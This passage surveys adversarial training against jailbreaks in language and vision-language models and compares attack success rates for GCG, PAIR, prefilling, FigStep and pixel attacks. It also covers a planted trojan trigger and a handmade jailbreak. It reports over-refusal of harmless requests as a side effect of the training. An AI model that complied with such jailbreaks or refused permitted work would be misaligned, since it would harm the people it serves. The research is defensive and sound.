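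Sheshadri and colleagues compared the original Llama-3-8B with two trained versions. One received ordinary refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without perturbations, and the other received refusal training with embedding and latent attacks added. The upper rows of the table give attack success rates in percent. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt optimizes a string of text, as GCG does, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. The last three rows measure ability. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, MT-Bench scores written answers, and compliance is the share of harmless requests that the model answers.

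| Test | Original | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Compliance | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Refusal training alone accounts for much of the improvement, though not against PAIR. The Llama-3 experiment did not test embedding and latent attacks separately, so the remaining gains could come from either. On Llama-2-7B-chat, training against embedding attacks alone cut the success rate of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness, though embedding attacks alone had left little room for improvement.

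The absolute success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0% with the HarmBench classifier, compared with 8.9% in the table, although the training methods ranked similarly. Sheshadri and colleagues also found a jailbreak by hand that hid the request in a question about history.

To see whether the target mattered, they repeated the Llama-3 training with untargeted attacks. This version damaged general ability less and gave similar or slightly worse protection in most tests, but it did much worse against GCG and prefilling. Both attacks push the model toward starting a compliant answer, as the targeted attack in training does.

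Training with targeted attacks also worked better against trojans. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models in which other researchers had planted a trigger for harmful answers, and trained them to prefer harmless answers without using the trigger. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. With the trigger "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, the score rose from −6.95 to −1.27 after ordinary training and to 2.78 after training with latent attacks. The developers knew that the trigger led to harmful text, so they could aim the attack at similar text. In Casper and colleagues' experiment, the trojans produced nonsense, and the training used no comparable text.

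This training may hide a capability without removing it. In another experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them repeatedly on only two examples of it. This restored 74.7% of the lost performance on average, or 59.9% if the initial training to forget had used latent attacks. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines what changes inside the model.

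### Why attacking embeddings is cheap

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) attacked only the embeddings. They wanted to use less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that runs GCG during training. Each GCG step runs the model on 512 candidate changes to the text. With five steps per example, R2D2 needs 5 × 513 forward passes and 5 backward passes to compute gradients, or 2,570 passes in total. An embedding attack has no candidates to test, so each of its ten steps needs only one forward and one backward pass. That is 20 passes in total, and R2D2 needs 128.5 times as many.

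R2D2 used 165.6 million passes over all of training, and the new method, CAT, used 234,000, about 700 times fewer. Some of this difference comes from the amount of training rather than the type of attack, since R2D2 ran for 2,000 updates on batches of 256 examples and CAT ran for 780 updates on batches of 64.

The budget in CAT limits how far each token's embedding can move. Xhonneux and colleagues set this limit relative to the average length of the model's token embeddings, with values of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. The loss has three parts:

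$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(c \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x')\right]$$

The first part makes the refusal *c* more likely under attack, the second makes the harmful answer *r* less likely, and the third keeps the good answers *y* to harmless requests *x*′ likely. The second part has no lower limit, so the model can keep reducing the loss by making the harmful answer ever less likely. In early trials, this part dominated the training and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cutoff, beyond which making the harmful answer less likely reduces the loss by almost nothing.

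Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this problem with a loss that uses log(1 − *P*), which levels off as *P* approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried that form but could not find a model that was both robust and useful. Since Sheshadri and colleagues did, the best form of the loss probably depends on the rest of the set-up.

A variant called CAPO needs no harmless training data. It compares the odds of the refusal over the harmful answer under attack with the same odds in the original model without an attack. If *h* is the logarithm of the ratio between them, the loss is

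$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for *h* is 2, so the odds should increase by a factor of about 7.4. Overshooting the target increases the loss, which removes the incentive to refuse everything.

### Whether the protection carries over to text

CAT uses no text attacks in training, yet it protected against several. The table shows how attack success rates changed in the five models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. AutoDAN, like PAIR, produces readable prompts, but it does so by recombining and mutating earlier ones. Each test used only 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so one request accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a success rate.

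| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Gemma-2B | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

A control experiment confirms that the embedding attacks caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. When they included an attack of one gradient step, it fell by 62.5 points.

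They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which take less compute, could replace GCG when testing models. The evidence is limited because all the models were versions of Gemma, and a correlation of 0.99 with the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four.

The protection did not reliably extend to PAIR, whose success rate barely fell against Mistral and did not fall against Phi-3-mini. A likely reason is that GCG adds a string to the unchanged harmful request, while PAIR rewrites the request as a story or a professional inquiry. The embeddings of the rewritten text can be far from the original embeddings, and CAT's perturbation budget covers only a small region around the originals.

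When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the embedding attack, it broke every model they had trained.

Models may also learn to refuse requests because of their style. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" Standard ability tests can miss this because they often present questions outside the chat format in which the model has learned to refuse. When Xhonneux and colleagues put 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 and Zephyr with CAT refused 217. The other models trained with CAT or CAPO refused 20 or fewer. CAT reduced MMLU scores by less than four points but harmed written answers more. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of 10, Mistral's score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Zephyr's from 7.28 to 5.51.

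### Mixing text attacks with embedding attacks

*MixAT* (2025) addresses the weakness against rewritten requests by moving the center of the attack. It first rewrites the harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies, then optimizes a perturbation around the embeddings of the new text. If *R*(*x*) is the set of rewrites, the permitted inputs are

$$\{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

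Half of the training batches use rewrites and half use the original requests. The perturbations are as small as CAT's, with a budget of 0.075 and ten steps, but they cover many regions of embedding space. Rewriting takes little compute because it needs no optimization.

The evaluation is stricter than in the earlier work because it counts a request as broken if any one of seven attacks succeeds. This is closer to the threat from a real attacker, who can keep trying. The table below gives this worst-case success rate, followed by the percentage of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. The harmless requests come from XSTest, which tests for over-refusal with questions that only sound dangerous. "Latent" is the method of Sheshadri and colleagues, retrained with their public code.

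| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 99 | 90 / 98 | 100 / 99 |
| CAT | 67.5 / 50 | 82.5 / 48 | 92.5 / 52 |
| Latent | 97.5 / 93 | 67.5 / 84 | 75 / 79 |
| MixAT | 15 / 74 | 25 / 40 | 15 / 40 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5 / 56 | 15 / 48 | 5 / 47 |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its own evaluation because it did poorly against attacks that rewrite requests. On Qwen2.5-14B trained with CAT, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests and AutoDAN on 0%, but two rewriting attacks, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 72.5% and 62.5%. MixAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 7.5% and TAP's to 5%. Its training included rewritten requests, but none produced by PAIR or TAP, so the protection extended to new attacks of a similar kind.

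Rewrites and embedding attacks both seem necessary in training. Training on rewrites alone left Zephyr with a worst-case rate of 77.5%, mainly because GCG and handwritten jailbreaks still worked. Alternating between the two, without combining them in one input, lowered the rate to 22.5%. The difference between that and MixAT's 15% could be chance, since three attacks on the same CAT model with different random choices gave worst-case rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. The large gap between CAT and MixAT is still convincing because it appears in all six models tested.

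MixAT caused severe over-refusal. After training, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-14B refused 60% of the harmless XSTest questions, and Qwen's MT-Bench score fell from 85.3 to 62.3 out of 100. Over-refusal is also hard to control. Three MixAT runs that differed only in their random seed answered 63%, 74% and 88% of the XSTest questions. The models learned to answer every harmful request with the same sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", which may have made them more likely to overuse it.

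*MixAT* also suggests that the results of latent training may be hard to reproduce. The Llama-3 model that Sheshadri and colleagues released had a worst-case rate of 40%, compared with 67.5% for the retrained version. On Zephyr, a version with a different benign loss lowered the rate to 52.5%, but the model's score on ARC-Easy, a test of basic science questions, fell from 81% to 32%. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that their method is sensitive to the dataset, layers and budget.

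### Results from 2026

More recent work aims to achieve similar robustness with less loss of usefulness or less training data. Fu and Wang added a penalty to CAT on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values, in line with their theorem, which favors values that are neither very large nor very small. They report a better trade-off between robustness and usefulness across six models and six attacks. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) trains on abstract personality traits, without harmful requests. It reports robustness comparable to that of latent adversarial training with 1,000 times fewer examples, and notes that the latent methods need more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce usefulness.

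*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a form of latent training in which both the attack and the defense take less compute than in training that updates all of a model's weights. Text attacks may also not need to be as strong in training as in use. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that training on adversarial strings of one length protects against quadratically longer strings. If so, mixing short GCG strings into MixAT might provide much of the benefit in the last row of the table with less compute.

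### From text to images

None of these language models received an image, so the experiments can't show that any of the methods stops an image jailbreak. They do give some reason for optimism about pixel attacks. Training against small embedding shifts also gave protection against GCG, even though an attacker limited to text can't make such small shifts. An attacker with an image can make them, so the training attack would resemble the real one more closely.

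That argument requires training on the image embeddings themselves. If a developer instead connected an image encoder to a language model already trained with CAT, the model would receive hundreds of vectors at positions that CAT never perturbed. CAT's perturbation budget would also be hard to interpret, because it is relative to the norm of token embeddings, and image embeddings often have much larger norms. Fu and Wang's penalty would not affect the image embeddings, because they come from the projector rather than the token embedding matrix. A similar penalty could be applied to the projector, but their experiments do not test this.

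Latent training on text alone has a better chance of carrying over to image attacks. By the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5, much of the visual information has moved into the text positions, where Sheshadri and colleagues apply their attacks. A perturbation there could imitate the effect of an image as well as a prompt. But an image jailbreak may produce quite different activations from a text-only attack, so it is unknown whether the perturbations do imitate images.

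The results for PAIR fit the expectation that training on small perturbations will do little against FigStep. MixAT's solution could be adapted to images by centering the perturbations on pictures that already contain harmful instructions. A developer who tries this should expect the same side effect, and will need harmless pictures of text, weapons or medicines to measure how often the model refuses them.

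## Experiments that attack image embeddings during training

The idea of perturbing a vision-language model's embeddings predates image jailbreaks. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) perturbed the embeddings of images and text instead of pixels and words. Its method, VILLA, was meant to improve accuracy rather than safety, and it set new records in visual question answering and several other tasks.

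Safety methods rarely perturb the embeddings of a real image. Instead, they optimize free vectors that replace the image, attack the pixels, or attack the hidden activations. These differences make it hard to tell whether it matters where the attack is applied.

### SafeMLLM

SafeMLLM, a method by Yin and colleagues, attacks the model with 16 vectors instead of an image. It places eight in front of the harmful request, where an image would normally go, and eight behind it, where GCG would append its string. Each vector starts as the embedding of a randomly chosen word. The attack then optimizes all 16 vectors and leaves the request between them unchanged.

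Unlike CAT, SafeMLLM sets no perturbation budget, so only the number and size of the steps limit how far its vectors can move. The same 16 vectors must work on every request in the batch, much as a universal jailbreak image must work on many requests.

For each request *x*, GPT-4 Turbo supplied a refusal *r* and the opening words of a compliant answer, *c*. Yin and colleagues left out the rest of the harmful answer because writing one for each request would have taken too much manual work. If *P* stands for the 16 vectors, the attack loss for one request is

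$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log p(c \mid P, x) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log p(c \mid P, x) - \log p(r \mid P, x)\big)$$

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) and λ is 0.1. The first term makes the compliant opening likely. The second, called the contrastive term, is large while the refusal is more likely than the compliant opening, and it levels off near zero once the order has reversed. Yin and colleagues did not simply minimize the probability of the refusal, because an attack can do that by making the model write nonsense. The defense loss has the same form with *c* and *r* swapped.

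One round of training runs as follows. The probabilities are invented to show the arithmetic for a single request.

1. Take four harmful requests from a set of 100, and four harmless questions about images from a set of 500.
2. Place the vectors around each request. Suppose log *p*(*c*) is −20 and log *p*(*r*) is −8, so that a refusal is far more likely. The attack loss is 20 + 0.1 × 12 = 21.2.
3. Hold the weights fixed and update the vectors 40 times to lower the attack loss, summed over the four requests. Suppose this brings log *p*(*c*) to −3 and log *p*(*r*) to −15. The contrastive term almost vanishes and the loss is about 3.
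4. Hold the vectors fixed and compute the defense loss, which is now 15 + 0.1 × 12 = 16.2.
5. Add the ordinary training loss on the harmless questions, which come with real images and no perturbation.
6. Update the weights once to lower the sum.

Training lasts 250 rounds. It changes the projector and the language model through LoRA adapters and leaves the image encoder as it was.

Yin and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and ran the optimized attacks from scratch on each trained model. The table gives the average attack success rates, in percent, for the two LLaVA models, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. ImgJP optimizes an image to make the model start complying with 25 requests, and the researchers then test the image on 100 others. VAA is Qi and colleagues' image attack. Neither attack limits how much the pixels can change. MM-SafetyBench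 pairs a harmless-looking question with a generated picture that contains harmful keywords. For R2D2 and CAT, Yin and colleagues trained the language model alone and then reconnected the image encoder and projector.

| Attack | Original | VLGuard | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 67.0 | 62.0 | 44.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| VAA | 48.8 | 8.8 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 63.0 | 52.5 | 39.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
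| AutoDAN | 82.5 | 71.0 | 36.0 | 29.0 | 0.5 |
| FigStep | 43.0 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 25.3 | 0.0 | 21.3 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

After SafeMLLM training, no attack succeeded on more than 6% of requests against any of the six models. CAT also did better than one might expect of a method that never perturbs the image positions, but its protection varied between models. On the larger MiniGPT-4, it only reduced ImgJP's success rate from 65% to 50%.

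FigStep never succeeded against any of the six models, which is the most surprising result because the containment argument does not cover written instructions. SafeMLLM has no fixed budget, so its vectors may reach states like those that written instructions produce. The models may also have learned to refuse too much, or become worse at reading text and so less able to follow instructions in an image. On MM-Vet, a set of 217 questions about images, total scores stayed level or rose, but the score for reading text fell from 22.6 to 13.5 in the smaller InstructBLIP and from 14.2 to 9.3 in the larger MiniGPT-4. LLaVA's reading did not get worse, so something else must have protected it. Neither of the harmless test sets focuses on typed instructions, so they do not establish whether the models now refuse everything in that format. The FigStep test also had only 50 requests, so zero successes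 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

Yin and colleagues removed parts of the method from the 13-billion-parameter models and ran ImgJP again. Removing the vectors in front of the request raised the attack's success rate from 0% to 5% on MiniGPT-4 and to 23% on InstructBLIP. Removing the vectors behind it raised the rates to only 2% and 1%. This fits the idea that the front vectors imitate an image. Removing the contrastive terms raised the rates to 23% and 18%. Training with the contrastive terms alone also let some attacks succeed, and the models often produced garbled text because both the refusal and the compliant opening became very unlikely. No removal raised the rate above 1% on LLaVA, so the ablations cannot show what protects that model.

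The loss on harmless questions is essential for some models. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's quality score for ordinary answers fell from 6.81 to 2.10 out of 10 on MiniGPT-4 and from 7.34 to 1.97 on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA, the score fell only from 7.45 to 7.29. One model trained without this loss refused to say how many sinks were in a bathroom.

Stronger attacks might do better against SafeMLLM. ImgJP optimized its image for 100 steps, following its original settings. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, 500 steps were much less successful than 10,000.

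### Keeping the embeddings stable

SafeMLLM trains the language model to refuse harmful requests even when its input is disturbed. FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, instead trains the image encoder to keep the embeddings of pixel-attacked images close to the original embeddings, which is meant to stop the disturbance from reaching the language model. The training uses no labels or harmful requests. It makes two passes through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image, and needs about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

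An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify attacked images correctly. It compared image and label embeddings by cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions. Training could therefore change the length of an image embedding without affecting the loss, but a language model receives the unnormalized vectors. FARE penalizes changes in both length and direction. The table compares the encoders in LLaVA-1.5 7B by their average score on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Each encoder's name includes the largest pixel change used in its training.

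| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE was better at preventing an attacker from dictating the answer. In attacks at 4/255, LLaVA produced the attacker's exact sentence in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with the encoder that FARE trained at 4/255. An attacker who only wants to spoil a caption has an easier task, because a caption can be wrong in many ways.

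Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, using the image attack and 40 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues. The table shows how many requests succeeded.

| Largest pixel change | Original CLIP | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 |

FARE removed much of the harm that the altered image added, even at 16 times the perturbation budget used in training. It did not stop the 12 or 13 requests that succeeded with an unaltered image, because an encoder trained to reproduce the original embeddings cannot teach the language model to refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

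Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested FARE and two later encoder methods, Sim-CLIP and AdPO, under larger pixel changes of 8/255. With FARE, LLaVA's average captioning score fell from 87.6 to 39.0 under an attack that used one reference caption. A stronger attack, which used several reference captions and then attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, reduced the score to 13.0. Sim-CLIP scored 11.2, and AdPO's robustness was about as limited as FARE's.

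Malik and colleagues attribute this limit to the requirement that the new embeddings stay close to CLIP's. They took a publicly available encoder that had been adversarially trained on web-scale image-text pairs and retrained LLaVA to use its embeddings. The resulting model scored 41.6 on captioning under the stronger attack and 96.1 without an attack, close to the ordinary model's 100.3. But this encoder was also trained on far more data than FARE. Another encoder, adversarially trained only to classify ImageNet pictures, also didn't have to stay close to CLIP, yet it scored just 7.3 under the attack. The amount and kind of data may therefore matter more than the requirement.

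The same work allows a rough estimate of how far pixel attacks move the embeddings. The cosine similarity between the projected features of attacked and clean images was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with the most robust model. If the vectors keep their length, the attacks move them by about 97% of that length with ordinary CLIP and 32% with the most robust model. A developer who applied CAT's relative budget of 5% to 7.5% to image embeddings would train on much smaller shifts than these. However, the attacks aimed to spoil captions, and a jailbreak might need a smaller shift.

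FARE's approach also extends to models that convert images into discrete tokens from a fixed set. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports that adversarially training only the tokenizer, without retraining the much larger language model, makes the full model more robust in captioning and question answering.

### Why a fragile encoder need not prevent refusal

Malik and colleagues also attacked pixels while training LLaVA's projector and language model. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model did worse than with no defense. Without an attack, its captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both were zero under the stronger attack. With the robust encoder, the same training raised the captioning score under attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. The training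 worked best with the encoder frozen. When it also updated the encoder, the captioning score under attack was only 35.1.

Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training of the whole model requires a robust encoder. SafeMLLM seems to contradict this, since it protects models that have ordinary encoders, but the two tasks probably need different information. The language model needs details that the attack has removed from the embeddings to describe an attacked picture, but it can refuse a typed request just by recognizing the request, which the pixel attack leaves intact. Refusal training can therefore work with a fragile encoder, as long as the harmful content is in the text.

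A low attack success rate does not show that the model still interprets images correctly. A model could refuse every harmful request under attack and still misdescribe every harmless picture. Encoder training protects the description but does not teach the model to refuse. However, the robust encoders of Malik and colleagues, like FARE before them, substantially reduced toxic output under image jailbreaks without any training on harmful requests, so the effects of the two kinds of training partly overlap.

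### Training the projector and the language model together

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, combined stable embeddings with refusal training. In their method, first called ProEAT and later E<sup>2</sup>AT, a pixel attack of up to 8/255 pushes the projector's output as far as possible from its output for the clean image. Training then updates the projector to reduce

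$$\|F_p(x_{\text{adv}}) - F_p(x)\|_2^2$$

where *F<sub>p</sub>*(*x*) stands for the embeddings of image *x*. Both terms come from the projector in training, whereas FARE compares its output with that of a frozen original. A projector that ignored the image completely would bring this loss to zero, so the method depends on its other losses to keep the embeddings useful.

Those losses come from joint training of the projector and the language model. A pixel attack optimizes an image toward a harmful answer, GCG optimizes a string of text for 20 steps, and the model learns to refuse when it receives both. It also trains on ordinary conversations. The weight of each loss is proportional to its recent average, so the larger loss counts more. The image attack always changes pixels and the text attack always changes tokens, and the method uses embeddings only to measure the damage.

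Lu and colleagues tested five kinds of jailbreak, three of which were text prompts written for language models. Their training lowered the average success rate on LLaVA from 45.2% to 5.4%. The rate was 43.8% with an encoder trained using FARE's approach and 11.2% with VLGuard. Their training worked less well against FigStep, which still succeeded on 18% of requests, down from 36%, while VLGuard stopped it entirely. The FARE-style encoder left FigStep at 34%, as expected, because a stable encoder still passes on legible words. Across all five jailbreaks, the average rate fell from 26.6% to 0.2% on Bunny, a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2. A model based on LLaVA judged the answers, so the absolute rates are somewhat uncertain.

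Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA and fell from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2, but the benchmark has only 60 questions, so changes of this size are weak evidence. The wording of the refusals had a larger effect. LLaVA scored 57.7% when it was trained on varied refusals written by GPT-4, but 50.5% when it was trained on one fixed refusal, which it also gave to legitimate questions. MixAT's models, which were also trained on a single refusal sentence, had a similar problem.

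Experiments on Bunny tested the image attack and the text attack separately, with one pass through the training data. Training with ten steps of GCG alone left the average attack success rate at 27%, the same as without a defense. Training with ten steps of the pixel attack alone reduced it to 7%. The average for the three text jailbreaks fell from 25% to 7%, although this training included no attack on text. Ten steps of GCG may have been too few to find attacks useful for training. The pixel attack follows a gradient directly and needs fewer steps, so training on it may work better even against text jailbreaks.

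Training with larger pixel changes also reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA, from 23% with a budget of 4/255 to 4% with 8/255 and 0% with 16/255. A page of text is far outside all three budgets, so the trend cannot be explained by the attack images falling within the range of changes used in training. Lu and colleagues suggest that larger changes act like image purification that preserves the picture's meaning, but they do not test this. The model may also refuse more as training becomes harder, since accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.4% when the budget rose from 8/255 to 16/255.

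In another experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced GCG with an embedding attack on the text and kept the pixel attack. The average attack success rate was 12%, compared with 7% for the version with GCG. FigStep's success rate was 41% instead of 7%, but the rate for attacks with pictures related to the harmful request fell from 27% to 0%. These figures are unstable, since the main results, apparently from the same combination of pixel attacks and GCG, give 18% for FigStep and 0% for the related pictures. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence on whether it is better to attack tokens or their embeddings.

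### Moving the attack while keeping the data

Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, come closest to a direct comparison of pixel and latent attacks. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. For each harmful request, *Y<sub>p</sub>* is the preferred safe answer and *Y<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected harmful one. DPO raises the odds of the safe answer relative to those in a frozen reference model. Weng and colleagues added an attack δ to the input *x* of the model in training:

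$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_p \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\text{ref}}(Y_p \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{f_\theta(Y_r \mid x+\delta)}{f_{\text{ref}}(Y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

*f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model in training, *f*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, which receives the clean input, and β controls how strongly the loss ties the two together. The full method, ADPO, also trains the reference model adversarially, so the developer runs attacks in two stages. The attack maximizes the probability of the harmful answer by changing either the pixels or the hidden activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, the same layers that Sheshadri and colleagues attacked within the language model.

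The training data were 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 harmless examples. The harmful pairs included written instructions and generated pictures, so the model had already seen jailbreaks of those kinds. The next table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5 7B, in percent, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. In the optimized test, MMPGDBlank, the attacker optimizes a separate image for each of 200 requests. "Typed" jailbreaks appear as text in an image, "mixed" ones come from FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, and "text" ones are jailbreak prompts with a relevant image. The last column is the MM-Vet score.

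| Training | Optimized image | Typed | Mixed | Text | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 22.2 | 55.1 | 42.0 | 29.9 |
| DPO without an attack | 33.0 | 0.7 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Pixel attack, DPO stage only | 8.5 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 9.1 | 28.9 |
| Latent attack, DPO stage only | 31.5 | 1.0 | 23.1 | 14.9 | 28.9 |
| Pixel attack, reference model only | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Latent attack, reference model only | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 23.4 |
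| Pixel attack, both stages | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 24.2 |
| Latent attack, both stages | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 25.1 |

When the reference model had adversarial training, it made little difference whether the attack targeted pixels or latents. The gap between 0.5% and 2.0% on the optimized images is the difference between one request and four. When only the DPO stage used an attack, attacking pixels was clearly better. The latent version did hardly any better than plain DPO on the optimized images and did worse on the mixed and text jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues suggest that this training overfitted to activation patterns that natural harmful requests do not share. The result is what one would expect if many perturbed states do not correspond to any real input, but a poorly chosen perturbation budget could have the same effect.

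Latent attacks also showed no consistent advantage on text jailbreaks, although they act on states in which image and text have already mixed. In the table, they were slightly better in one of the three pairs and worse in the other two.

The most robust versions were less useful. With pixel attacks in both stages, the MM-Vet score fell by about a fifth. In LLaVA-1.6, the same training cut the success rate of optimized images from 48.5% to zero, but the score on OCRBench, a test of reading, fell from 500 to 433 out of 1,000. SafeMLLM had no comparable drop on MM-Vet, but its data, loss function and number of training rounds were different, so the comparison does not show that embedding attacks preserve usefulness better than pixel attacks.

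Yin and colleagues compared attacks in all three places. In one version, they replaced the eight vectors before the request with a real image and attacked its pixels, while still optimizing the vectors after the request. In a latent version, they perturbed the image and text representations at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They then tested each model against ImgJP.

| Model | Place of attack in training | Seconds per round | GPU memory (GB) | ImgJP success (%) |
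|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | Pixels | 84.4 | 32.9 | 5 |
| LLaVA 7B | Embeddings and hidden layers | 55.7 | 31.9 | 10 |
| LLaVA 7B | SafeMLLM's free vectors | 20.7 | 30.3 | 6 |
| LLaVA 13B | Pixels | 263.6 | 66.1 | 0 |
| LLaVA 13B | Embeddings and hidden layers | 192.4 | 64.2 | 3 |
| LLaVA 13B | SafeMLLM's free vectors | 38.7 | 57.5 | 0 |

SafeMLLM was about as robust as pixel training and took between a seventh and a quarter of the time per round. With 100 test requests, a difference between 5% and 10% could be chance. Yin and colleagues attribute the time saved to the number of image vectors, since a real image in LLaVA occupies 576 positions and SafeMLLM uses eight in its place. The latent version supports this explanation, because its attack doesn't need to run the image encoder at every step either but still took 2.7 to 5 times as long as SafeMLLM. An attack on all 576 embeddings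 of a real image would probably save much less time.

Neither comparison varies only the location of the attack. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the attacks also differ in how many vectors they change and whether an image is present. Weng and colleagues kept the data and the loss the same, but limits on pixels and activations have different units, so there is no obvious way to make them equal. A limit on activations that was too small or too large could explain some of the apparent weakness of latent attacks. Neither experiment gave every method the same amount of computation. SafeMLLM could have trained for four to seven times as many rounds in the time that pixel training took.

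Yin and colleagues compared the attack locations only under ImgJP, a pixel attack, which favors the model trained against pixel attacks. This makes SafeMLLM's equal result more impressive, but it leaves open which version would best resist text jailbreaks or FigStep. Weng and colleagues tested other jailbreaks but did not include a version that attacks only the embeddings. Isolating the effect of location would require perturbing the same images at their pixels, embeddings and hidden activations, tuning each perturbation budget with equal effort, and repeating each run with several random seeds.

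## Experiments with representation rerouting

For representation rerouting, Zou and colleagues choose examples of harmful content and a few layers where training changes the model's activations on those examples. They don't need to choose a perturbation budget because they run no attack during training.

### The training procedure

Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the original activations, while the other contains LoRA adapters, which are the only weights that change. Both copies process the same examples, and the loss compares their activations.

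The harmful set, which Zou and colleagues call the circuit breaker set, pairs harmful requests with harmful answers. An uncensored language model wrote them, and the researchers removed any that closely resembled the HarmBench requests used for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and questions from XSTest, so good XSTest scores are weak evidence that the released models don't over-refuse.

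Llama-3 already refuses many harmful requests, so its activations on a harmful example may partly represent a refusal. To avoid this, Zou and colleagues included harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. Leaving out this step raised the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 5.8%. They also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing behavior. Without the refusals, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but the model's general ability declined.

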